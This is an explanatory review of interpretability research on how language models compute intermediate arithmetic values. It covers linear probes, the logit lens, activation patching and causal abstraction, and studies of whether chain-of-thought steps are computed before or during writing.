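The labels reveal a weakness on the fourth sub-question that the overall scores hide. When GPT-5.4 answered the sub-questions separately and directly, with the correct earlier answers supplied, it got 85% to 87% of the first three right but only 66% of the fourth. The build-up of errors along the chain, which Gu and colleagues emphasise, seems to be a small part of the problem. In their averages across models, the error rate on the fourth sub-question was 33.0% when models had to use their own earlier answers, and still 28.3% when they had the correct ones. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie in the fourth sub-question itself, which often requires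 both a calculation and a fact.

When models got all four sub-questions right but had to answer the full question directly, they were correct only about 60% of the time. Writing out a chain of thought raised this accuracy by 21.9 percentage points. It made no difference when three of the sub-answers were wrong, so writing steps helped models combine facts but did not supply missing ones.

Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues (2023), in *World Models for Math Story Problems*, generated sub-questions automatically. Annotators first turned 1,019 word problems into diagrams of who has what and how the quantities are related. In one problem, Will has $83, spends $47 on a game and wants to know how many $4 toys he can buy with the rest. A program can use the diagram to generate questions about the $36 Will has left as well as the 9 toys. For the problems GPT-3 solved, it correctly answered only 64% of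 such intermediate questions.

The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-3 used shortcuts, but they acknowledge that the wording of the automatic questions could explain some of the failures. A model may also compute a value but be unable to report it when asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but then described its method incorrectly, so a wrong reply about the $36 would not prove that GPT-3 never computed it.

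### What the labels are for

Researchers can use step labels to find where a model made a mistake. In the problem about Will's toys, suppose a model writes 83 − 47 = 44 and then 44 ÷ 4 = 11. Someone with only the correct final answer can tell that 11 is wrong, but someone with the step labels can also tell that the subtraction was wrong and the division was correct given 44.

If the model answers directly, researchers can look for the label 36 in its hidden states. They can train a probe on many problems of this form, with the correct intermediate value as the target, and test whether the probe can read that value before the answer appears.

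Labels also let researchers predict a specific wrong answer. If researchers could change the 36 in the hidden states to 40, a model that used this value would answer 10, while a model that had reached 9 some other way would still answer 9. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the answer changes, since almost any damage to a network can change its answer.

### Looking for correct solutions in latent reasoning

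Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, used step labels to study Coconut and CODI, two kinds of continuous-thought model, which reason without writing. CODI is similar to Coconut but passes each hidden state through a small extra network before feeding it back in. The researchers built both kinds from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Each of the four resulting models took six unwritten steps, called latent tokens, before it answered.

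They first checked whether the models needed the latent tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when cut off before the first latent token, so there was little reason to look for reasoning in those tokens. The latent tokens did matter on GSM8k-Aug, a version of GSM8K with many more training problems and solutions written as bare equations. Replacing the tokens with averages over other problems lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 percentage points.

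In 125 of the 1,319 test problems, the last step of the labelled solution did not give the correct answer, so the labels were incomplete. That left 1,194 problems in which to search for known solutions. A further experiment required every number to be a single token and no two numbers in a problem or its solution to be the same. Only 460 problems, about a third of the original set, met these conditions. They are probably easier than average, because longer solutions are more likely to repeat a number and so be excluded.

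Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched by translating each latent token into the ten vocabulary tokens it most resembled. They then worked backward from the answer to check whether all the steps of a correct solution, which they call a gold trace, appeared in a possible order. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The strongest numbers in Coconut's latent tokens were 30, then 40, then 70, as in the labelled solution.

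When the models answered correctly, the researchers found at least one gold trace in 93% of cases for Coconut built from GPT-2, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. For these figures, the numbers that go into a step could come from the question. When those numbers also had to appear in the latent tokens, the rates dropped to 65% for Coconut built from GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the others, which suggests that most of the models store the results of steps and little else. Longer solutions were harder to find. For that same GPT-2 model, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

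With ten tokens at each position, some solutions could match by chance, so the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. Even with five tries per problem, they found one only 2% to 8% of the time. The problems that the models got wrong are a tougher comparison, and there the researchers still found the correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases.

### Changing a number in the question

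Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the 460 problems in an experiment that didn't rely on a known solution. They took the strongest number in each latent token and listed the calculations that could have produced it. Then they changed a number in the question and checked whether the latent token changed as each calculation predicted.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. A latent token in the CODI model built from Llama contained 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, 5 + 22 − 10. The table shows the results of changing the question.

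| Change | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 | What the latent token contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The labels also show where a calculation went wrong inside the model. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals, the model correctly got 16 for Izzy, but the strongest number for the pair's total was 40 instead of 38. The model then answered 400 instead of 380.

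For the Coconut model built from GPT-2, the researchers reconstructed a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The rates were much lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. They were also up to 49 points lower for the Coconut model built from Llama, although that model is larger.

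Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that these models mostly follow the expected steps, and describe the gold traces as correlational evidence. Changing the question gives better evidence than finding a number, but it also changes everything that depends on that number, so the model might compute the 17 without using it to reach the answer. Both kinds of model had also learned from correct solution steps in training, so it is less surprising that such steps are readable. When the researchers trained models that could answer with or without latent tokens, leaving the tokens out lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8k-Aug by 5.9 points and changed the accuracy of the other three by at most 2.4 points.

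### Where step labels mislead

Most problems have several correct solutions. For Beth's cookies, a solver could compute 2 × 12 = 24 per batch and 4 × 24 = 96 in all, without the 8 in the labels. A solver could also divide 8 dozen by 16 to get half a dozen each, without computing 96. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a collection of alternative solutions, with a median of five per problem, and still missed some. In one problem, three people have 40, 36 and 46 crabs. The labelled solution adds the first two numbers to get 76, but Coconut's latent tokens contained no 76. The model seems to have added all three numbers in one step. A missing value may therefore mean only that the model solved the problem another way.

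Finding the labelled values can also mislead, because the labels describe what a solver could compute, not necessarily what this model computed. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so Bailey started with 100 − 40 = $60. Coconut added the 40 instead of subtracting it and answered 140, but the search still found the correct solution because a 60 was among the ten tokens for the answer. In PrOntoQA, one of the sets of logic puzzles, the labels give six steps of deduction. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that one can solve every puzzle by repeatedly choosing whichever category the text mentions most often, so a model could score 100% without making any of the labelled deductions.

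Numbers that take several tokens are hard to detect, because translating a hidden state into vocabulary tokens can't reveal a number that has no token of its own. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore let "5" stand for 0.5. The search failed on a problem about watermelons, where the labels had 30/100 for 30% but the model apparently stored just 30. Researchers can avoid these difficulties by using small whole numbers, as Kudo and colleagues do, but their findings may not carry over to larger numbers.

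Small numbers also make it harder to keep training and test problems apart. The language that Hupkes and colleagues invented has only 882 expressions with two numbers, and they trained on 3,000 examples of that length, so only longer expressions could be new to the network. A language model's training data certainly includes 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6, even if it doesn't include "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3". Such a problem can test whether the model combines the two sums, but it is a poor test of whether the model can add. Similarly, if 2 + 3 appears in both the training and test problems for a probe, the probe may learn to recognise that pair of numbers instead of the value 5. To prevent this, researchers can train the probe on sums such as 1 + 4 and test it on 2 + 3.

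## How to read and change intermediate values inside a model

When a model answers "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" directly, the intermediate value to read or replace is B = 5. This value can first appear at the 3 at the end of the second equation, since the model hasn't processed the whole sum before then.

### Training a probe

A hidden state in Llama 3 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and nobody can spot a 5 in it by eye. A probe can learn to. The usual kind is linear:

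predicted digit = argmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state for one token at one layer. *W* is a grid of weights with 4,096 columns and ten rows, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Multiplying a digit's row by *h* and adding the digit's entry in *b* gives its score, and argmax picks the digit with the highest score.

To train the probe, researchers run the model on many problems of the same form, save *h* each time, and pair it with the correct value of B. They then adjust *W* and *b* until the correct digits score highest, without changing the language model. They usually train a separate probe for each layer to see where the value becomes readable.

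This probe has about 41,000 adjustable weights, enough to memorise the labels of a few hundred problems, so only its accuracy on new problems counts. Even then, the test problems must not repeat sums from the training problems. Mehrafarin and Konstas had a similar difficulty with probes trained to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would produce the right answer if copied into a direct run. Because states from the same chain resemble one another, the researchers split the data by question and never tested a probe on a chain it had trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes still ranked a successful state above a failed one about 84% of the time on average.

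### How much the probe itself learns

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They tested probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since ELMo can't have learned these labels, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its score on the part-of-speech task minus its score on the control task.

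| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the small network can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

For the equations, a control task could assign a random digit to each pair of numbers, so that 2 + 3, for example, is always labeled 7. If a probe learned these labels almost as well as the real sums, its accuracy on the real sums would mean little. The control is useful only if the same pairs appear in training and testing, because the probe can only guess the random labels of pairs it hasn't seen.

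Neither precaution prevents a probe from doing the addition itself. Suppose the hidden state contains only the 2 and the 3, each stored as a size along its own direction. A linear probe can add the two sizes to get a total *x* and give each digit *s* the score 2*sx* − *s*². When *x* is 5, the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so the probe picks 5. The same weights work for pairs that weren't in the probe's training data. One safeguard is to try the probe on layers where the inputs are already readable. If it can't read the sum there, it probably can't do the addition by itself.

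### The logit lens

Every language model already contains a reader of hidden states, namely the final step that turns the last layer's hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to earlier layers:

token scores at layer *l* = *h* at layer *l* × the model's own output matrix

The result is the token the model would output if layer *l* were the last. At the end of the prompt, for example, the lens might show 5 as the top token in some middle layers and 6 in later ones. The lens requires no extra training, so it can't have learned to add. But it would miss a value, such as the 5, if the model stored it in a different form from the one it uses for output.

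### Why a readable value may not be used

Even if a probe finds a 5, the model may have reached 6 without using it, for example by adding 1 + 2 + 3 in one step. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many different probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the hidden state. Their accuracy doesn't show which of those directions, if any, the model uses.

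*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found clear differences between where probes could read the count and where changing hidden states affected the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that contained objects, but changing those states no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing the hidden states altered the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them.

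Llama's month arithmetic is a similar case. Feucht and colleagues could read a circle of months from the starting month's token at every layer. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably read the circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. A researcher with only the first result might have concluded that Llama adds by moving around the circle.

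Amnesic probing tests whether a model needs a value by erasing the information a probe reads and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that early work with this method found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the model depends on the information. The method is hard to apply well because the researcher has to remove all of the targeted information and nothing else.

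### Copying B from another run

Researchers use activation patching to replace the 5, which is a stricter test than erasing it. They run the model on "A = 1 + B, B = 4 + 4", for which the answer is 9, and save the hidden state of the last 4 at one layer. Then they run it on the original problem, overwrite the hidden state of the 3 at the same layer with the saved one, and let the model continue. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for such methods, that an advantage of copying from a real run is that the model receives only values it would actually produce, which isn't true if researchers insert noise or a constant.

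The new answer gives a clue to what the copied state contained:

| Answer after the copy | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 6 | The model doesn't use this state, or can still get the old value elsewhere |
| 7 | The state supplied only the second number, so the model added 1 + 2 + 4 |
| 9 | The state supplied the sum 8, both 4s, or the finished answer |
| Anything else | The copy disrupted the computation |

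The answer should also depend on the layer at which the state is copied. Copying before the first layer is the same as typing a 4 in place of the 3, which makes the correct answer 7. Copying after the last layer changes nothing, because no later token reads that state. If the model works out B at this token, copying at some layer in between should make it answer 9.

To check whether the state supplied the finished answer, researchers can copy from "A = 0 + B, B = 4 + 4" instead. In that prompt B is still 8, but A is also 8, so a model that receives B will answer 9 and one that receives A will answer 8.

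It is harder to tell the sum 8 from a pair of 4s that the model has yet to add. Researchers can try to change one of the two numbers alone, which should work only as long as the model holds them separately. This requires swapping part of a hidden state:

new state = *h* + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*′ − *R*ᵀ*h*)

Here *h* is the original state, *h*′ is the state from the other run, and the columns of *R* are the directions that carry the value. The formula replaces the components of *h* along those directions with those of *h*′ and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. In distributed alignment search, researchers train *R* until the swaps produce the predicted answers. They then measure the interchange accuracy, which is how often swaps on new problems produce the predicted answer.

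Feucht and colleagues used this method to locate addition in Llama. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add, and the model gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now swap the result. The MLP had evidently combined the two inputs.

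### Testing a whole procedure

An interchange test on B checks a single value. Causal abstraction is the broader claim that a network carries out a stated procedure, such as "add the two numbers to get B, then add 1 to get A". The claim holds if each value in the procedure has a counterpart in the network, and the procedure and the network always give the same answer when a value and its counterpart are changed in the same way. Researchers therefore write down a procedure first, then search the network for its values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

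Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, were the first to apply this approach to a large general-purpose language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They asked Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two given amounts and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. They considered four procedures that each always give the correct answer. The table shows the best interchange accuracy for each procedure, next to the approximate accuracy with random directions in place of trained ones.

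| Procedure | Value they swapped | Accuracy | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then the upper | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Check both limits, then combine | Whether the price passes each check | 86% | 50% |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| Compare the price with the range as a whole | The range | 72% | 60% |

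Alpaca therefore seems to check the limits separately, as a person might. The directions also worked under new conditions. Directions found with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 were 95% accurate with a range of $2.51 to $5.51. Accuracy was 83% both when the team added irrelevant text to the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

These checks matter because the search for directions is a form of training and can find meaningless patterns. In an untrained network, the search reached up to 69% accuracy, about the same as always giving the more common answer. Accuracy fell to 0% under the new conditions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other procedures might also fit Alpaca.

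A more serious objection is that the results depend on the kind of search researchers allow. Wu and colleagues assumed that each value lies along straight directions in the hidden state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without some such restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any procedure. In one experiment, they used a flexible map between network and procedure to get an interchange accuracy of 100% from untrained language models, on a task of working out who receives an object in a sentence.

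This doesn't undermine the Alpaca result, where the method used straight directions and failed on an untrained network. But it means that high interchange accuracy is convincing only when the map is simple. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no case was known in which a pretrained large language model stored such a value in a non-linear form, so restricting the test to simple maps seems reasonable. Researchers may still be tempted to relax this restriction, because methods with non-linear components did substantially better at locating values in a competition based on the MIB tests (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

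### Where GPT-J works out a result

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, made an early and influential use of patching on arithmetic. They gave GPT-J pairs of questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" that differed only in the numbers. For each pair, they copied the output of one attention or MLP module from the first question into the second, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved toward the first result:

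effect = ½ × [(*P\**(*r*) − *P*(*r*)) ÷ *P*(*r*) + (*P*(*r′*) − *P\**(*r′*)) ÷ *P\**(*r′*)]

Here *r* is the first question's result and *r′* is the second's, and *P* and *P\** are the probabilities before and after the copy. The effect is large if the copy makes *r* much more probable and *r′* much less probable.

Three places stood out: the first MLP at the tokens for the numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs compute the result. But the later MLPs could also be only passing on the numbers.

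To test whether a module carries the numbers or the result, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A module that carries the numbers should still have a large effect, because the numbers differ, while one that carries the result should have almost none. The later MLPs at the last token had accounted for 40.2% of the MLPs' total effect, but with these pairs their share fell to 4.4%. The effect of attention hardly changed. The MLP share fell similarly in Pythia 2.8B and the first LLaMA.

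The later MLPs were also much less important when GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%), so their role isn't simply to output numbers. The experiment shows where the computation happens but not how. Later studies of helices and heuristics in GPT-J tried to explain how it works.

Unlike a sum of two numbers, a sum of three has an intermediate value like B. GPT-J got fewer than 10% of three-number problems right, so the team trained Pythia 2.8B on a small set of them, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. The later MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, 2025) has since isolated partial sums in the hidden states of four open models on such problems and studied their influence on the answer.

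### Four stages of addition in Llama 3

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used probes and the logit lens to follow addition through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. The model correctly answered 97% of sums with one to six digits. Yan trained the probes on the hidden state of the last token in prompts such as "Calculate: 347 + 231 =", kept a fifth of the problems for testing, and averaged the results over five runs.

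| What Yan looked for | Where it became readable |
|---|---|
| The form of the sum (larger number first, smaller first, or both equal) | By layer 14 |
| Whether each column produces a carry | From layer 14, almost perfectly by layer 19 |
| The sum | A sharp rise around layer 16, almost perfectly from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High accuracy after layer 28 |
| The answer as the top token in the logit lens | First between layers 23 and 31 |

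Yan groups these results into four stages: recognising the form of the problem, computing sums and carries, representing the result as digits, and preparing the output. This order resembles the way a person works through a sum, and Yan takes it as evidence of computation rather than memorisation. The probes could detect the sum several layers before the lens could, which shows why researchers use both.

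The boundary between the second and third stages is doubtful. Yan tested the sum in narrow ranges such as 500 to 509, where the possible answers differ only in their last digit. The probe for the sum was therefore reading the last digit, yet the probes for single digits detected that digit only nine layers later. Much of this delay may be due to the amount of data, because the sum probe had 400 examples of each sum, or 4,000 per range, while the single-digit probes had only 1,000 problems in total.

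Being able to read carries from Llama's hidden states doesn't show that Llama uses them to add, either. Adding the units of two numbers produces a carry exactly when the last digit of the sum is smaller than the last digit of either number. In 38 + 26 = 64, for example, 4 is smaller than 8. A hidden state that contains the sum and one of the numbers is therefore enough to work out the carry, even if the model added by a method that never uses one. Yan acknowledges that the study shows only what can be read, and suggests patching as the next step.

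### Reading a mistake before the model writes it

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, asked whether a model's hidden states contain the right answer when it is about to give a wrong one. They studied Gemma 2 2B, which writes one digit at a time, and used probes to predict the hundreds digit from the hidden state at the equals sign. The model got 98.6% of three-digit sums right, so they collected its mistakes to build a set of 800 sums, about half of which it had answered wrongly.

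One set of probes was trained to predict the digit Gemma was about to output, and another to predict the correct digit. Both were more than 90% accurate in the last layers. A probe that read only Gemma's own answer would have found the correct digit about half the time, so the second set must have used other information. Probes that gave each digit a separate score or read the digit as an angle on a circle worked, but one that read it as a size on a straight line failed at every layer.

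The second set of probes might have done the addition themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where probes could read each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes couldn't read the correct result there, although a probe able to add should have been able to compute it from those digits. They tentatively conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probes learn to clean up.

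Gemma may have given the correct digit a high score but the wrong digit a slightly higher one. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that Gemma's intermediate values contained information that was missing from its output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model that always chooses the first of two options, but whose score for the second reveals which is correct. A probe could be right every time this model was wrong without finding anything that the output scores lacked.

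Sun and colleagues could still use probes to tell, more than 90% of the time, whether Gemma was about to get the digit right, either by comparing the two predictions or by training a probe to predict mistakes directly. They then applied these error detectors, without further training, to addition steps in chains of thought for word problems. The detectors were about 85% accurate when Gemma wrote each step as an equation. When Gemma wrote freely, the best detector, trained on bare sums of up to five digits, was 72% accurate. This suggests that Gemma represents results similarly in bare sums and in written steps.

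The researchers also had a detector flag doubtful steps and asked Gemma to redo them. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best wording of the request, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the correct ones unchanged. Detecting errors was evidently much easier than getting the model to fix them.

### Which conclusions each test supports

The table applies the tests to the 5 in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3".

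| Test | If it succeeds, one may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, tested on new sums | The 5 is readable at that token and layer | Whether the model or the probe did the addition, and whether the model uses the 5 |
| Probe with a control task | The probe's accuracy is not mostly memorisation | Whether the probe adds the 2 and the 3 itself, and whether the model uses the 5 |
| Logit lens | The state already favours "5" as an output token | Whether the model uses it; if no 5 appears, whether it exists in another form |
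| Erasing what the probe reads | The answer depends on something the researchers removed | Whether they removed only the 5 |
| Patching a whole hidden state | The model uses something in that state | Whether it is the 5, the 2 and the 3, or the answer |
| Patching from a sum with the same result | A large effect means the state carries the numbers; a small one, after a large effect with different results, points to the result | How the model gets from the numbers to the result |
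| Swapping only B's directions, with 9 as the predicted answer | The model uses a value there as the procedure says | Whether it also has other routes to the answer |
| Many such swaps, with simple directions and an untrained network for comparison | The procedure describes what the network does on problems like these | Whether another procedure fits as well, and whether this one holds for other problems |

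## Whether sub-answers are computed before the steps are written or during them

A model that writes "B = 5, A = 6" might have worked out both numbers while reading the question, or it might work out each number as it writes it. Kudo and colleagues titled their 2024 study of this question *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, then published it under its current title in March 2026. The written steps are part of the calculation if the model works out the numbers as it writes, but they may be only an explanation composed afterwards if it had the numbers before it started.

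### Looking for B at every token

Kudo and colleagues generated problems at five levels of difficulty. The easiest needs one addition and the hardest needs three, as in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2". The levels in between need two additions and differ in whether the equations are listed in the order they can be solved and whether one of them is irrelevant. Level 3 is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where B is the sub-answer and A is the final answer.

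They trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a problem and chain totalling 40 tokens, with two variables, requires 2,240 probes. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with them. They counted a value as computed from the first token at which a probe predicted it with at least 90% accuracy.

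Kudo and colleagues examined nine models and concluded that language models compute both the sub-answers and the final answer as they write, rather than by the time they finish reading the question. In Qwen2.5-7B at level 3, probes read B correctly 50.5% of the time before the chain began, and A only 17.9%. Once the chain was under way, both figures rose to between 95% and 100%.

Kudo and colleagues also used patching, replacing the question's hidden states with those from other problems. This had little effect on the chain. The models depended mainly on the text they had just written, a recency bias. The team therefore regards the chain as faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the answer.

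The 90% threshold makes the result look more clear-cut than it is. A probe that reads B correctly half the time does far better than guessing, so the hidden states contain something related to B before the chain starts. This could be B itself in half of the problems, an approximate value of B in all of them, or just the 2 and the 3.

The results for direct answers are also hard to interpret. Without a chain, Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of the answers right, but the probes read B correctly before the answer only 69.1% of the time. So the model must have solved some problems where the probe misread B. Either it reached the answer without computing B separately, or it computed B and the probe missed it.

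### Deciding what to calculate

A model can also prepare for a calculation without doing it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on iGSM, a set of generated word problems, and looked for signs of planning before the first written step.

In one of the easier problems, the question is how many backpacks Central High has. Each Dance Studio has 17 School Daypacks, and each Film Studio has 13 Messenger Backpacks. The number of Film Studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. Each Film Studio also has School Daypacks, 12 more than its Messenger Backpacks and Central High's Film Studios combined. Other sentences describe a different school, and all the sentences come in random order.

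All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small. Central High has 7 Film Studios (17 + 13 = 30, which leaves 7). Each studio has 9 School Daypacks (12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which leaves 9) and 22 backpacks in all. The answer is 16, because 7 × 22 = 154, which leaves 16. The hard part is mostly working out which quantities matter and in what order to compute them.

The networks trained on solutions that contain only the quantities the answer requires. They learned to write such solutions, and solved 99% of new problems of the same length as those in training. A 12-layer network trained on solutions of up to 21 operations still solved about 84% of problems that needed 32. Dziri and colleagues saw no such generalisation in GPT-3's multiplication, though the 12-layer network's longer problems had more steps, not larger numbers.

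On ordinary test problems, the correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps, which is hard to achieve without planning. Given "X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X, Y = X + 2" and a question about Y, a solver that computed whatever it could would often also compute E, which Y doesn't depend on.

To look for the plan, the team stopped the network at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They added the name of one quantity and trained a probe to tell whether the answer required it. The probe was right 95% to 99.9% of the time on ordinary test problems. The team also trained a small adjustment to the network's input, so the probe wasn't purely linear, but the same procedure worked much less well on an untrained network.

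The plan also seems to form layer by layer. In a 20-layer network, early layers identified the quantities closest to the question, and later layers identified those further back. This fits another result, that a 16-layer network solved longer problems than a 4-layer network twice its size.

The evidence that the network follows its plan comes from its mistakes. It is indirect, because Ye and colleagues did not change the plan inside the network to see whether the solution changed. When they replaced the question with one about another quantity in the same problem, the network sometimes included an unnecessary step in a correct solution. The probe correctly identified the quantities computed in these steps as unnecessary only 17% to 49% of the time. It mostly found them marked as necessary in the hidden states before the network began writing.

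Ye and colleagues compare this planning to the way people work backward from a question, though people usually write the plan down. They also found that, before the question had appeared, a probe of the model's hidden states could identify which quantities depended on which others with more than 98% accuracy, including quantities the answer did not require. People seldom work out dependencies this early, but it makes sense for the network to do so because it can't revise those hidden states once it has read the question.

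### Planning early and calculating late

The two studies are compatible. To plan the solution of "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", a model has to determine that B must be computed first, and it can do that without computing that B is 5. Likewise, a person can tell that the multiplication in 36 × 58 + 14 comes first before working out the product.

Ye and colleagues trained probes to read the value of each quantity, but they labelled every value "not known" until the solution had stated it. A probe trained on those labels would learn to output "not known" even if the network had already worked out the value. Their paper is therefore not evidence that calculation happens late.

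*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives more direct evidence, using probes to track the final answer through Qwen3-32B's chains of thought. When the model had to decide whether a count was odd or even, the probes could not read the answer until it had counted all the digits, and in a puzzle about cycles in a network of points, they could not read it until the model had followed a complete path. On some tasks, especially those that depend more on meaning than on explicit steps, the probes picked up a hint of the answer early on, but these early readings were less accurate than the answers Qwen gave when it had to reply directly. A model about to write a chain may therefore put off work that it could do at once.

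All the evidence for late calculation has the same weakness. When probes fail to read a value, researchers infer that the model has not computed it.

### A digit that probes miss

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether that inference holds for the simplest possible value, a digit in the question itself. The experiment used ten copies of a GSM8K word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their hidden states at a later token must come from that digit. Researchers call two prompts that differ in a single token a minimal pair.

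Shalev Merin tried to read the digit at the last token of the prompt with two kinds of probe. An ordinary probe took one prompt at a time as input, as in Kudo and colleagues' study. A minimal-pair probe took each hidden state minus the average over all ten copies, which removes what the copies share. Merin tested both kinds on problems they had not been trained on. The table shows the percentage of digits they read correctly, with the range over layers or loops. Guessing would give 10%.

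| Model | Ordinary probe | Minimal-pair probe | Best ordinary probe after thousands of training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12–14 | 75–98 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13–27 | 58–99 | 52 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 15–23 | 92–97 | 36 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 14–17 | 72–92 | 31 |

For the last column, Shalev Merin used 5,249 training questions with the two smaller models and 45,249 with the two larger ones.

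The hidden state contains the digit, but changing the digit shifts the state only slightly, while changing the question shifts it much more along the same directions. Subtracting the average over the ten copies of a question removes the shift caused by the question. Computing that average requires all ten copies, so a minimal-pair probe can show that the digit is present but can't read it from a new prompt.

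Even when a probe finds a sub-answer, the model may not have computed it. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about the benches in a nearby park and varied their colour. At the end of the prompt, the minimal-pair probe identified the colour word 99% to 100% of the time. If the model's activations there encode even an irrelevant word, they surely encode the 2 and the 3 in "B = 2 + 3", so when a probe finds a 5, the addition may have happened in the probe rather than in the model.

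The objection applies less to Kudo and colleagues' problems than to word problems, because all their equations look alike and there is less background to obscure a digit. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", ordinary probes identified the last digits of both numbers at least 96% of the time. But even on level 3 problems, an ordinary probe at the last prompt token identified the first digit of B's equation only 59% of the time, while minimal pairs identified it every time. Under the 90% rule, the 2 in "B = 2 + 3" would therefore count as missing.

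### Telling a computed value from a copy

Shalev Merin therefore devised a protocol for a value such as B = 5. Each part rules out a less interesting explanation for a successful probe.

The hidden state may contain only copies of the 2 and the 3. To allow for this, the protocol measures how well the same kind of probe predicts the sum's remainder after division by 5 when given only the digits. This score is called the copy ceiling. If a probe on the hidden state beats it, that shows the model has combined the digits somehow.

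Combining digits is not the same as adding them. A network that jumbles the 3 and the 2 together may make 3 + 2 and 3 − 2 equally easy to read. The protocol therefore includes an operation swap, which compares problems that are identical except for a plus or a minus sign. If the model has computed B, the hidden state should favour the sum in one and the difference in the other. After removing what the copies explain, Shalev Merin measures the share of the remaining variation in hidden states that each candidate accounts for:

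*D₊* = share of the sum − share of the difference, on plus problems

*D₋* = share of the difference − share of the sum, on minus problems

*I* = (*D₊* + *D₋*) ÷ 2

A hidden state that always favours sums raises *D₊* and lowers *D₋* by the same amount, so the bias cancels out in *I*.

Random mixing can still produce a positive *I*, so Shalev Merin ran 420 simulations to see how large it can get by accident. The simulated hidden states contained copies of the digits and a generic mixture of them, but no computed value. *I* never exceeded 0.19 times *N*, the average share of the candidate that the problem requires. The protocol's threshold is 0.30 times *N*, about one and a half times that maximum.

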